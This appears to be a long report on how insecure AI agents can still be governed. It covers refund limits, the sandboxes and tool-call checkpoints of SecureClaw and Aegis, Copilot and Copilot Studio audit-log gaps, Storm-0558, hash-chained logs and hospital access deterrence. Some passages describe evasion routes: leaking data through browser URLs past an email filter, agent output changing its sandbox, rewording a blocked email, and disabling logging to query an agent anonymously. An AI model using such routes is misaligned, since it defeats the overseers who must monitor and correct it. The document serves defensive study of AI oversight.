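Jing's early versions also had flaws that didn't depend on the agent being misled. One version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it. Another let an attacker use the same approval twice. Jing fixed both by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid only once. A gap remained in the real sandbox, which stopped programs from writing files outside their workspace but let a program delete a file on another disk volume.

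### A refund agent with a daily limit

A hypothetical shop has an AI agent that can grant refunds, and its payment system accepts at most 20 refunds a day from the agent, of up to $50 each. Even if an attacker completely controls the agent's decisions, the shop can lose at most 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day. The owner can work out this maximum without knowing how the model works or how often it falls for tricks. The shop can reasonably use the agent if it can afford that loss, and should lower the limits if it can't.

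The calculation depends above all on the limit being secure. If the agent can edit the number 20 or reset the counter, so can an attacker who controls the agent. This is a realistic worry. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used agents that run on their users' computers and found that all four enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the part that processes incoming text. Fogel described cases where an agent's own output had changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

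The limit also has to cover every way of giving away money. An agent that can issue gift cards or change the price of an order can cost the shop more than $1,000 without granting a single refund. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each has its own counter, the maximum rises to $10,000. If two copies share a counter but read it at the same moment, both may find 19 refunds recorded and each grant a twentieth. Each refund can be permissible by itself, so software that checks them one at a time won't detect when the total exceeds the limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies limits on accumulated actions as one of the main gaps in current systems.

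Even if it works perfectly, a limit of $1,000 a day restricts only the total the agent can refund each day. If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can take $2,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. If nobody checks the refunds for a month, the loss can reach $30,000. A misled agent might also reveal customers' addresses, which no refund limit prevents, or use up the day's refunds so that customers with genuine complaints get nothing. The shop therefore needs other restrictions and someone to review what the agent has done.

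The limiter can sit outside the agent, which makes it much easier to protect. It can be a few lines of code on a payment server that the agent cannot modify, and a programmer can test those lines thoroughly. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, apply this idea more generally by giving the power to act to a separate executor, which carries out only the exact request that a policy has approved. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. They acknowledge that the protection fails if an attacker takes over the executor.

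### "The Two Boundaries"

In *The Two Boundaries* (2026), Alan McCann of the company Mashin argues that governance fails wherever a system can do more than its rules cover. McCann imagines an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks outgoing emails for sensitive information. The filter does not check the browser, so the agent can still send the information out by opening a web address that contains it.

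He uses a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 to argue that better filters can't fully solve the problem. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, imagine that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden email. Someone could take any calculation that sends no email and add an instruction to send a forbidden one when the calculation finishes. The new program would break the rule only if the calculation finished, so the checker could also tell whether any calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

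McCann proposes taking away the program's power to act directly. The program can only submit requests in a fixed format, and a single checkpoint grants or refuses each one. McCann has used computer-checked proofs to show that a system built this way can subject every action its programs can express to the checkpoint. The refund limiter works on the same principle. It can easily check whether a $60 refund exceeds a $50 limit, whatever program or model requested it.

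Rice's theorem is less damaging to other methods than McCann suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still block every violation if it sometimes refuses harmless programs too. The simplest such checker refuses everything. A designer can accept more refusals to get fewer violations, as users of CaMeL do when they turn on its policy checks.

Complete coverage also doesn't guarantee a good result. Although every refund in the shop passes through the limiter, a misled agent can still give away $1,000 a day without exceeding any limit. McCann acknowledges that his method will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

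McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance of at least one unmonitored action is 63% after 100 actions, assuming the actions are independent. But an unmonitored action is not necessarily harmful, and most of what an agent does is innocuous. The calculation is too optimistic when there is an attacker, who will look for the unmonitored route and may use it the first time. So a gap in coverage is a serious weakness in any rule that has to hold against attackers, but it leaves the rest of a company's governance in place, as Gentile's one unnoticed model does. In McCann's example, the company can still investigate a leak and compensate the customers. He deliberately leaves accountability out and analyzes only the technical enforcement of rules on actions.

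### Where the security requirement moves

If "system" means the language model, prompt injection shows that an insecure system can still be governed. The shop's model is insecure and will probably stay that way, but the owner can set a limit on refunds, enforce it, see when the agent reaches it, and withdraw the agent.

Gentile could reply that the system includes the payment server. If the security policy is to lose no more than $1,000 a day in refunds, the agent and the limiter together may well be secure. This reply saves her claim by moving the security requirement from the model to the layer around it. When only that layer enforces a rule, the layer does have to be secure. This requirement is also more useful than requiring a secure model, because engineers know how to protect a small piece of ordinary software but not how to make a language model immune to deception.

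Even then, "cannot" is too strong. Jing's sandbox had a gap, but it still stopped most of the attacks that reached it. Some of the shop's obligations also do not depend on the limiter. According to Constantin, Deliverance AI holds that banks remain accountable when their agents fail. On that view, a customer whose money has gone to a stranger can hold the bank responsible without first showing whether the model or the limit was at fault.

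## Microsoft 365 Copilot: gaps in an audit log

A shop that limits its AI agent to 20 refunds a day knows the most it can lose, but it needs a complete and unaltered audit log to find out who got the money. In 2025, researchers reported two gaps in the logs that Microsoft keeps for its business customers. In both cases, Microsoft's software had failed to write some of the entries, and no intruder had tampered with the log.

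### Files missing from the log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can summarise and answer questions about the files a company stores with Microsoft. When it opens files for an employee, the company's audit log should show which ones. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relies on the log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes gave him information from a file without leaving a record of it. He then found that users could cause this gap deliberately by phrasing a request in a certain way.

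Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft and described the company's response in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft released a full fix on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but not "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security staff use to look up known flaws. On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. The flaw was at least a year old by then. According to heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

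Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Korman. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* cites only his article. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, published by Office 365 for IT Pros, describes a test after the repair in which the log did show the files Copilot had used. That test confirms the repair but not the original gap. The two accounts differ slightly. Korman wrote that the log was empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros described an entry that lacked the file's name. Either way, a company that searched its log for everyone who had opened a document would have missed the access through Copilot.

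Despite the gap, access control still worked, and Copilot could only use files that the employee already had permission to see. But a company can't easily refuse files to people who need them for their jobs, so it relies on the log to discover misuse and prove it later. Korman gave the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor.

*Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports no specific harm from the flaw. This is only slightly reassuring, because a company would have used the missing log entries to discover any harm.

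Microsoft told Korman that it assigns CVE numbers when customers need to take action, and that this repair would reach them automatically. That reasoning is fair for the repair, but the repair did not restore the missing entries. A company that had used its log to clear an employee of leaking a document might have needed to reopen the case, and could not have known this unless somebody told it.

### Missing changes in Copilot Studio

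Companies use another Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, to build their own AI agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative changes to an agent that should appear in the log. In late August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog made some of these changes to a test agent and waited 24 hours for the entries. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the log did not show when someone:

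- removed the requirement to log in to an agent
- turned off the recording of its conversations
- shared it with other people in the company
- published a new version of it.

A malicious employee with permission to edit an agent could have removed the login, turned off the recording, published the new version and then questioned the agent from outside as an anonymous user. Microsoft's log of conversations covers only users who have logged in, so it would not have shown the questions either. The employer could still have used its sign-in records to find out who had been working in Copilot Studio, but not what any of them had changed.

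Datadog reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and repaired it by 5 October, and Datadog's retest found all four kinds of entry. On 13 November, the entries for removing the login and for turning off the recording of conversations were missing again. Those two changes are probably the most valuable to an attacker. Microsoft planned another repair for 15 January 2026. The next day, Datadog found that one of the two missing entries sometimes appeared. In March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the remaining problem.

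Datadog sells software that analyses such logs, so it has an interest in publicising their gaps. Microsoft confirmed the original finding, but the evidence for the later regression comes from Datadog alone. If Datadog is right, a company that tested its log in October and found it complete could have been wrong to rely on it a month later.

### Storm-0558: a log at extra cost

In an earlier case the log entries existed, but only customers who paid extra could read them. In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated the case for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the hackers to China. The hackers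 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for signing login tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. A second flaw in Microsoft's login system let them use the key to forge tokens for almost any mailbox on the service.

The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual patterns in MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and earlier alerts had been false alarms, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. The hackers had taken about 60,000 emails from the department.

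The forged passes made the hackers look like legitimate users, so anyone checking only user names would probably have concluded that officials were reading their own mail. CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) explains that the log entries were suspicious because they contained the identifier of an application that did not normally open mailboxes there. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

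The State Department could read MailItemsAccessed because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which included a premium logging service. A customer with a cheaper licence could not have run the same check. Microsoft then used such entries to identify the other victims, according to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025). If any of those organisations lacked the premium service, Microsoft could read entries about their mailboxes that they could not read themselves.

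The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that charging extra for such logs "should stop". By then Microsoft had begun to include them in its standard service, a change it rolled out between September 2023 and June 2024. It also began keeping entries for 180 days by default instead of 90. Even so, when Microsoft repaired the Copilot flaw in August 2025, a customer on the standard settings would have had no entries from before about February, and Bargury had described the flaw six months before that.

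Microsoft's pricing determined which customers could see what happened in their own mailboxes. Within each customer's organisation, an administrator similarly decides which employees can search and export the log by assigning them the "Audit Reader" role. CISA recommends least privilege, since the log contains a lot of information about colleagues' activity. But if only administrators can read the log, nobody else can check what they did. Software can enforce a list of permitted readers, but people have to decide who should be on it, which is a question of governance.

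### What a log must contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what an auditor needs from the log of an AI agent. In their main example, a company's agent looks up customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it contained information it should not have. The auditor has to reach a verdict with five parts, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

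Here s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule or violated it, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection that makes the evidence trustworthy. Each part of the verdict requires a different property, or "dimension", of the log:

- **Action recoverability:** the log contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
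- **Lifecycle coverage:** it contains the stages around each action, such as failed attempts, retries and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** it contains the information needed to decide whether an action broke a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** an auditor can trace an action back through tools and agents to whoever started it.
- **Evidence integrity:** an auditor can detect changes to the entries.

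A log can have an entry for every action and still be nearly useless. If it shows that an agent made 100 database queries but not what data the agent requested, an auditor can't reconstruct any of them. The auditor also needs context. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, the auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the check.

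People's decisions also belong in the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and settings were in use, but also who approved the model and whether anyone had waived a normal requirement. Companies often leave this information in emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance in the same log as the technical events, each with the name of the person responsible, their reasons and any conditions.

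### "Undecidable"

Nian and colleagues analyze only rules that a computer can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". An auditor who applies such a rule to a log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable because the log lacks the necessary information.

They prove a result about the third possibility. Suppose that deciding a rule requires certain fields, such as the user, the file and the time. If one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable because the log cannot supply everything the decision requires. They admit that this is not deep, but it is important because omitting one field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many entries the log contains.

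For example, a company might allow only its payroll staff to open the salary file. If its log records who used Copilot and when, but not which files Copilot opened, nobody can tell from the log whether employees followed this rule or any other rule about particular files. More entries of the same kind would not help. A rule against using Copilot at night would still be easy to check, because the log records when people used it.

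The result applies only to fields that are necessary for a decision. If a rule requires actions to be approved and to take place in daylight, an entry at midnight proves a violation even though the log has no field for approval.

An auditor also has to notice that something is missing before answering "undecidable". Copilot's log looked complete. A customer who searched it for the salary file in early 2025 would have found the accesses that Microsoft's software had recorded, assumed there were no others, and answered "complied" when the correct answer was "undecidable". If Microsoft had notified customers, they would have known which of their conclusions to withdraw, even though the missing entries could not be restored.

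### A hash chain with three entries

Someone with access to a log may also change what is in it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. People can change entries without detection. |
| 1 | Append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together. |
| 2 | Hash-chained. Changing an entry breaks the links that follow it. |
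| 3 | Signed. Outsiders can verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them. |

Levels 2 and 3 produce a tamper-evident log, in which people can detect later changes but not necessarily prevent them. Such logs usually use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues built a small program that does this with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and starts the chain from the fixed value "GENESIS".

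With a simpler function, a reader can check a chain by hand. The chain starts from 10. For each entry, the function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of the file, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens file 12 | 10 × 7 + 12 = 82 | 82 |
| Ben opens file 47 | 82 × 7 + 47 = 621 | 21 |
| Ana opens file 30 | 21 × 7 + 30 = 177 | 77 |

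Suppose Ben wants to hide what he read, and changes 47 to 15 in his entry. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 82 × 7 + 15 = 589. The fingerprint should be the last two digits, 89, but the log has 21. If Ben replaces the 21 with 89, the next entry's fingerprint is wrong, because 89 × 7 + 30 = 653 gives 53 and the log has 77.

Ben can then replace the 77 with 53. This makes the chain consistent again, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the change. To catch him, the auditor needs something Ben could not change, such as a copy of the original final fingerprint, 77, on another computer. The auditor also needs that copy to show that someone has deleted the last entry, because the first two still fit together without it. Signatures also protect the log, as long as Ben does not have the secret key that produces them. They are less useful against the company that owns the log, since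 it holds the key and can sign a rewritten history.

(Two digits are far too few for real use. Ben could write 147 instead of 47, and the fingerprint would still be 21. SHA-256 fingerprints have 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that produces the same one.)

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) put the outside copy on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single company controls. Their system publishes one fingerprint per batch of entries. With 100 entries in each batch, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries. In tests on simulated agents, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. A company that already shares a trusted auditor with its partners may be able to get the same protection more cheaply by other means. The blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed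 on anyone to trust.

These safeguards can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. Suppose Ben opens file 47 through an assistant that writes no entry. The log then contains only Ana's two entries. The first still has the fingerprint 82, and the second has 04, the last two digits of 82 × 7 + 30 = 604. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets the same numbers, and a copy of the final fingerprint on another computer would also be 04, so both checks pass even though Ben's access is missing from the log.

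Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder protects the events that reach it but is not designed to ensure that every event does. It also cannot guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the computer are true, because a hash chain protects false entries just as it protects true ones.

Storing both of Microsoft's logs on a blockchain would not have prevented the gaps. Korman and Datadog found them by taking known actions and then checking the logs for them. Any customer can do this, but it only tests the actions that somebody thinks to try, and the regression in Copilot Studio is a reason to repeat it regularly. A more thorough solution is to send every action through a checkpoint that writes the log entry before allowing the action. The log is then complete if nothing can bypass the checkpoint, which is the condition Anderson set for his reference monitor in 1972.

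### How strong is the evidence?

Nian and colleagues make a claim similar to Gentile's, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They also call security a prerequisite for auditability. If both claims are true, nobody can be held to account for what an insecure agent does. They offer three kinds of evidence.

For the first, Nian and colleagues used a program called Agent Audit to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The scan did not examine whether the projects kept good logs. The researchers infer that projects with such basic problems are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The count is also uncertain, since only 134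 findings were in the highest confidence category. When they ran a later version of the program on another agent, OpenClaw, it reported 680 problems and then classified 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the false-alarm rate may be lower for other agents.

The second piece of evidence is Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call an agent makes before the call runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged about six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The attack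 set is too small to show much about how Aegis would fare against a determined attacker, but the short delays are good evidence that keeping a well-protected log need not slow an agent down.

Aegis also counts against the idea that the agent itself must be secure. It sits between the agent and its tools, and can record what a misled agent tries to do as accurately as what a well-behaved one does. This weakens Nian and colleagues' argument that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. The recorder and the route to it still have to be secure, as with the shop's refund limiter.

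The third experiment concerned missing logs. The researchers had several agents write a text together, and hid a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the right key could work out which agent had written which part, even without a log. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers from the material, this fell to between 21% and 24%, while the methods they compared it with got no more than about 4%. The technique can suggest which agent wrote a leaked email, but it can't show which files the agent read first, whether anyone approved the email, or what an altered log used to contain. It also only works if someone has set up the signal in advance.

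Nian and colleagues point out that they developed all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited any working system. However, their framework doesn't depend on these experiments. The result about missing fields follows from logic, and the Microsoft cases illustrate it better than the scan does.

### Identity, readers and the power to act

Even a complete, unaltered log is of limited use if it records the wrong person's identity. The Storm-0558 hackers forged other people's identities and were detected only through the application's identifier. An anonymous visitor to a Copilot Studio agent has no identity to record. Agents also delegate work to one another. Aegis records which agent made a call but not always the chain of requests that led to it, so an auditor may be unable to trace the call to the person who gave the instruction. Accountability therefore needs security to protect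 identities as well as the log's completeness and integrity.

Someone also has to read the log. The State Department had the same kind of log as other customers with the same licence, but its staff had written a rule for searching it and followed up an alert that might have been another false alarm. Microsoft ran the service but learned of the intrusion from a customer, much as Anthropic probably learned of the unauthorised Mythos users from a journalist.

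Letting more people read an audit log is not always better. Ojewale and colleagues warn that companies could use audit logs for surveillance of their workers or customers. They recommend recording as little personal information as possible and logging every access to the log itself. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypts each entry with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private. But encryption doesn't determine how much the auditor should see. The company still chooses which keys to hand over, unless a court or a regulator can compel it to hand over more.

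People also can't tell from a log alone why something happened. A log can show that a bank changed its chatbot's settings on Monday and that the chatbot gave bad advice on Tuesday, but as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, people still have to judge whether the change caused the advice and who was at fault. Sometimes they can assign responsibility even when an important log is missing. Microsoft had no records showing how or when Storm-0558 obtained the company's signing key. It investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know nine months later. The Cyber Safety Review Board nevertheless concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this on interviews with 20 organisations and on a comparison with other cloud companies, which had protections that Microsoft lacked.

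The missing records therefore prevented the Board from establishing how the key was stolen, but it could still judge whether Microsoft had taken enough care. "No accountability without auditability" is right about questions that investigators can answer only from the log, but it is too strong as a general rule, because they can also question people and compare a company's conduct with what others do.

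The Board could also put pressure on Microsoft, which a log cannot do. Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft in September 2023 and soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it. It did not publish a correction until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it intended to.

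## Hospital records: access logs that deter misuse

The Cyber Safety Review Board judged Microsoft long after the hackers had read the emails. Some computer scientists think much of security should work by letting people act, recording what they do, and holding them accountable for misuse afterward. If they are right, the owner of a system can govern it without preventing every breach. Hospitals are a good test because they often give staff broad access to patients' records. In 2018, one hospital tried a mild form of deterrence on employees who had abused that access.

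### Deterrence in place of locks

Lampson (2009), in *Usable Security*, argued that security outside computing depends mainly on deterrence. A burglar can get through the lock on a front door, but the small chance of going to jail makes burglary not worth the risk. Deterrence is harder on the internet because victims struggle to find the culprit. Lampson's remedy was to accept risky input only from people or organisations that someone can punish, for example with a fine, dismissal or exclusion from a community. Often undoing what they did is enough, and he called this the financial system's main tool for security. Access control can then be very permissive, but the audit log becomes crucial because it supplies the evidence.

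Lampson's scheme still requires security. He described it as a form of access control, since the computer refuses access to anyone who is not accountable. It must identify each user, but it no longer has to check in advance whether each action is proper.

Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, count violators as punished only if they end up worse off than if they had not broken the rule, ignoring unrelated luck. In their example, Bob steals a rare book, sells it for $5,000 and then wins $10,000 in a lottery. A $4,000 fine would not punish him, because he would still have made $1,000 from the theft. A $6,000 fine would, even though the lottery has made him richer overall.

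To deter Bob beforehand, the fine also has to make up for his chance of escaping. If he thinks the shop has a one-in-ten chance of catching him, the fine has to exceed $50,000, because 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000. If he is sure the shop will catch him, any fine above $5,000 is enough. Better detection can therefore replace harsher punishment. Feigenbaum and colleagues call someone accountable if there is any chance that a violation will be punished, but a one-in-a-million chance would meet that definition and deter almost nobody.

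In *Information Accountability*, Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues (2008) argued similarly that restricting access is not enough to protect privacy, because people can easily copy information or infer private facts from public ones. They imagined Alice, who reads and chats online about her child's chronic illness. An employer rejects her, and she suspects that a background check marked her as likely to incur high health costs. In their view, the employer harmed her by misusing the information, and she should not have to hide her interest in the illness.

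Weitzner and colleagues take the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as their model. It lets credit bureaus collect a great deal of data but restricts what anyone may use the resulting reports for. A lender that refuses a loan has to justify the decision from specific data in the report, and the consumer can see the data and demand corrections. Weitzner and colleagues call the Act a success but give no figures on how often companies break it. Alice would also have trouble using such a law, since she can only suspect what the employer looked at. Weitzner and colleagues therefore propose that every organisation handling personal data should log how it uses the data.

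### Why hospitals leave access broad

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to know about allergies within minutes. If the hospital's software wrongly refuses a request for the record, the patient may die, which is worse than losing some privacy because the software wrongly granted one. The US health privacy rules in eCFR's *Technical safeguards* therefore require hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency.

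Many hospitals use a feature called "break-the-glass", named after the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm. The American Medical Association explains that users must authenticate again and give a specific reason before they can open a restricted record. Security or compliance staff monitor each use. The user gets the record immediately, and the hospital can deal with any abuse later.

This arrangement fails if exceptions become the normal way to work. At a group of hospitals in central Norway in 2006, staff could temporarily raise their own access rights. In a single month, 43% of the 12,258 users did so, more than 295,000 times, and opened the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients this way. At one minute per use, checking a month's log would take about 4,900 hours, or a month's work for about 30 people. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for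 Healthcare Systems*, concluded from a hospital's logs that auditing them for misuse was infeasible because the log was too large and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative.

Henry (2025) reports in *Myth or fact?* that some organisations nevertheless require break-the-glass for all patients. This probably makes the log less useful, because staff who have to explain every access will soon type the same few words each time.

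### A warning on the same night

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large US academic medical centre. Between 1 January and 31 July 2018, the centre's system for monitoring access to patient records flagged 444 employees, all professional medical staff, who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access to say that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. It did not email the other 225.

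| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so that punishment would not distort the results. It then disciplined all the offenders, including those it had seen commit repeated violations and had said nothing to.

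Both groups worked under the same rules and monitoring system. The log alone did not stop 40% of the unwarned employees from offending again, probably because they had no sign that anyone was reading it. In terms of Bob's theft, the email raised the expected chance of detection without changing the punishment. It may also have worked by teaching staff a rule they had not understood. The centre prohibits employees from opening even a relative's record without prior written authorisation, and some may have thought that doing so was harmless. The trial can't separate the two explanations.

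The trial also can't show how many employees the log had deterred from a first violation, since everyone in it had already committed one. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, which suggests curiosity about a particular person. Someone who copies thousands of records to sell them might respond differently to an emailed warning. The results also cover only the access that the system flagged, so an employee who asked a colleague to look instead would have counted as a success.

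The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, but its methods section says the centre chose the employees randomly, and Veeva's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a randomised trial. Chance cannot explain a gap of 38 percentage points between groups this large, but a biased choice of whom to warn could explain part of it. The paper's account of its statistics also includes a sentence about Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which evidently belongs to another study. Culbertson was also the chief executive of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists the company as the trial's lead sponsor. The result comes from one centre over seven months, and other hospitals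 should probably expect a smaller effect.

Even a much smaller effect would count against Gentile's "cannot". The centre's policy allowed only authorised staff to open a record, but at least 444 employees violated it, so by that policy the system was insecure against its own staff. The centre still set rules, noticed violations, intervened and disciplined the offenders. Jiang and colleagues call the email an "access control measure", but it worked by persuading people not to use access they still had.

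### A nurse who could not prove her case

The European Court of Human Rights case *I v. Finland* (2008) shows the risk of giving hospital staff broad access to patient records while keeping a poor log. A nurse with HIV was a patient at the public hospital where she worked. In early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis. Staff had free access to the patient register at the time. The system logged only the five most recent times each file was consulted, identified the department but not the person, and deleted these entries when the file went back to the archives.

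She sued the health authority responsible for the register. A Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had unlawfully opened her record. It ordered her to pay more than €5,000 towards the authority's legal costs.

The Finnish government argued before the European court that hospitals could not verify every request in advance because staff often needed records immediately. It said hospitals had to rely on detailed instructions, the high moral standards of their staff and a legal duty of secrecy. This resembles Lampson's position but lacks the audit log on which that position depends.

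The court ruled for the nurse and awarded her €33,771.80, including costs. It found that she would have been in a better position if the hospital had either restricted access to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened her file. It also held that a right to claim compensation was not enough, and that the state owed her protection to "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access occurring in the first place". No hospital that allows emergency access can meet that standard literally, but the court had good reason to want prevention, because compensation could not make her diagnosis private again.

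The poor log made it impossible to hold any colleague to account. But the poor log did not protect the state, because Finnish law required the hospital to secure its records and the log's failings helped prove that the hospital had not done so.

### When deterrence can replace prevention

Deterrence can replace prevention only if investigators can tell who acted, the log is intact, someone reviews it, there is a person to sanction, and the harm is small or reversible enough to deal with afterwards. Security has to provide the first two conditions. Health.mil's *Access Controls* (2022), guidance for the US military health system, explains that each user needs a unique name or number so that reviewers can connect them to the actions in the audit log. It says such identifiers "ensure accountability", which is too strong, because if a nurse leaves a computer unlocked and a colleague uses it,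 the log will record the colleague's actions under the nurse's name. The US rules therefore also call for passwords or other proof of identity, and list automatic logoff among the safeguards. An administrator who can rewrite the log, or software that omits some entries, would also undermine deterrence.

Reviewing logs and sanctioning staff are mainly tasks for managers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires US hospitals to review audit logs regularly and to sanction employees who break the security rules. *Administrative Safeguards*, a guide to these requirements, adds that sanctions deter staff only if staff understand the consequences. A hospital can do this fairly easily because it knows its employees and can dismiss them.

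It has no such power over a foreign hacker. Mulligan and Schneider (2011), in *Doctrine for Cybersecurity*, list deterrence through accountability among the past approaches to cybersecurity that had not proved effective. This objection is fair for anonymous attackers, who Lampson had acknowledged are hard to find, but weaker for deterrence inside a hospital. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research that found unauthorised access by employees accounted for about a quarter of health information breaches, so most breaches would still require other defences.

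Deterrence is also less adequate when the harm is serious. A hospital can restore an altered record from a backup, and it can often tolerate one employee's glance at a neighbour's file if it can prevent the next one. But it can't undo the publication of a whole database, and no punishment of an employee would make up for the harm.

### Deterring an AI agent

Suppose the hospital gives an AI agent access to its records to write summaries for doctors. eCFR already covers access rights for "persons or software programs". The agent can have its own account, and the system can log every record it opens. If the agent uses a doctor's account instead, the log will contain the doctor's name, and a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the doctor or the agent opened a file.

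Sanctions are harder to apply to an AI agent. The US requirement to sanction offenders covers "workforce members", and a hospital cannot usefully dismiss or fine a program. An email like the one in the trial would add text to the agent's input. The agent might follow it, since developers train models to follow instructions, but it might not have that text in its next session, or it might follow text planted by an attacker instead. Under Feigenbaum and colleagues' definition, punishment must make the violator worse off by the violator's own measure of benefit. Nobody can assume that an agent has such a measure, or that threatening to make the agent worse off would change what it does.

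Patients can sue and regulators can fine the agent's operator, meaning the hospital or company that runs it. In some cases people can also sue the developer. A nurse who is tempted to open a neighbour's record can remember the warning and stop, but the operator is usually absent when the agent opens a file. It has to respond to the threat of penalties in advance, by testing the agent, restricting its permissions or deciding not to use it. Deterring the operator works by prompting these preventive measures, so it cannot replace them.

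If an agent's operator is unknown, an outside service could demand a deposit and keep it when the agent breaks a rule. Lampson suggested a similar arrangement for people, with bonds posted in anonymous cash. The service would still have to detect violations, and the deposit would have to be larger than what the operator could gain from one.

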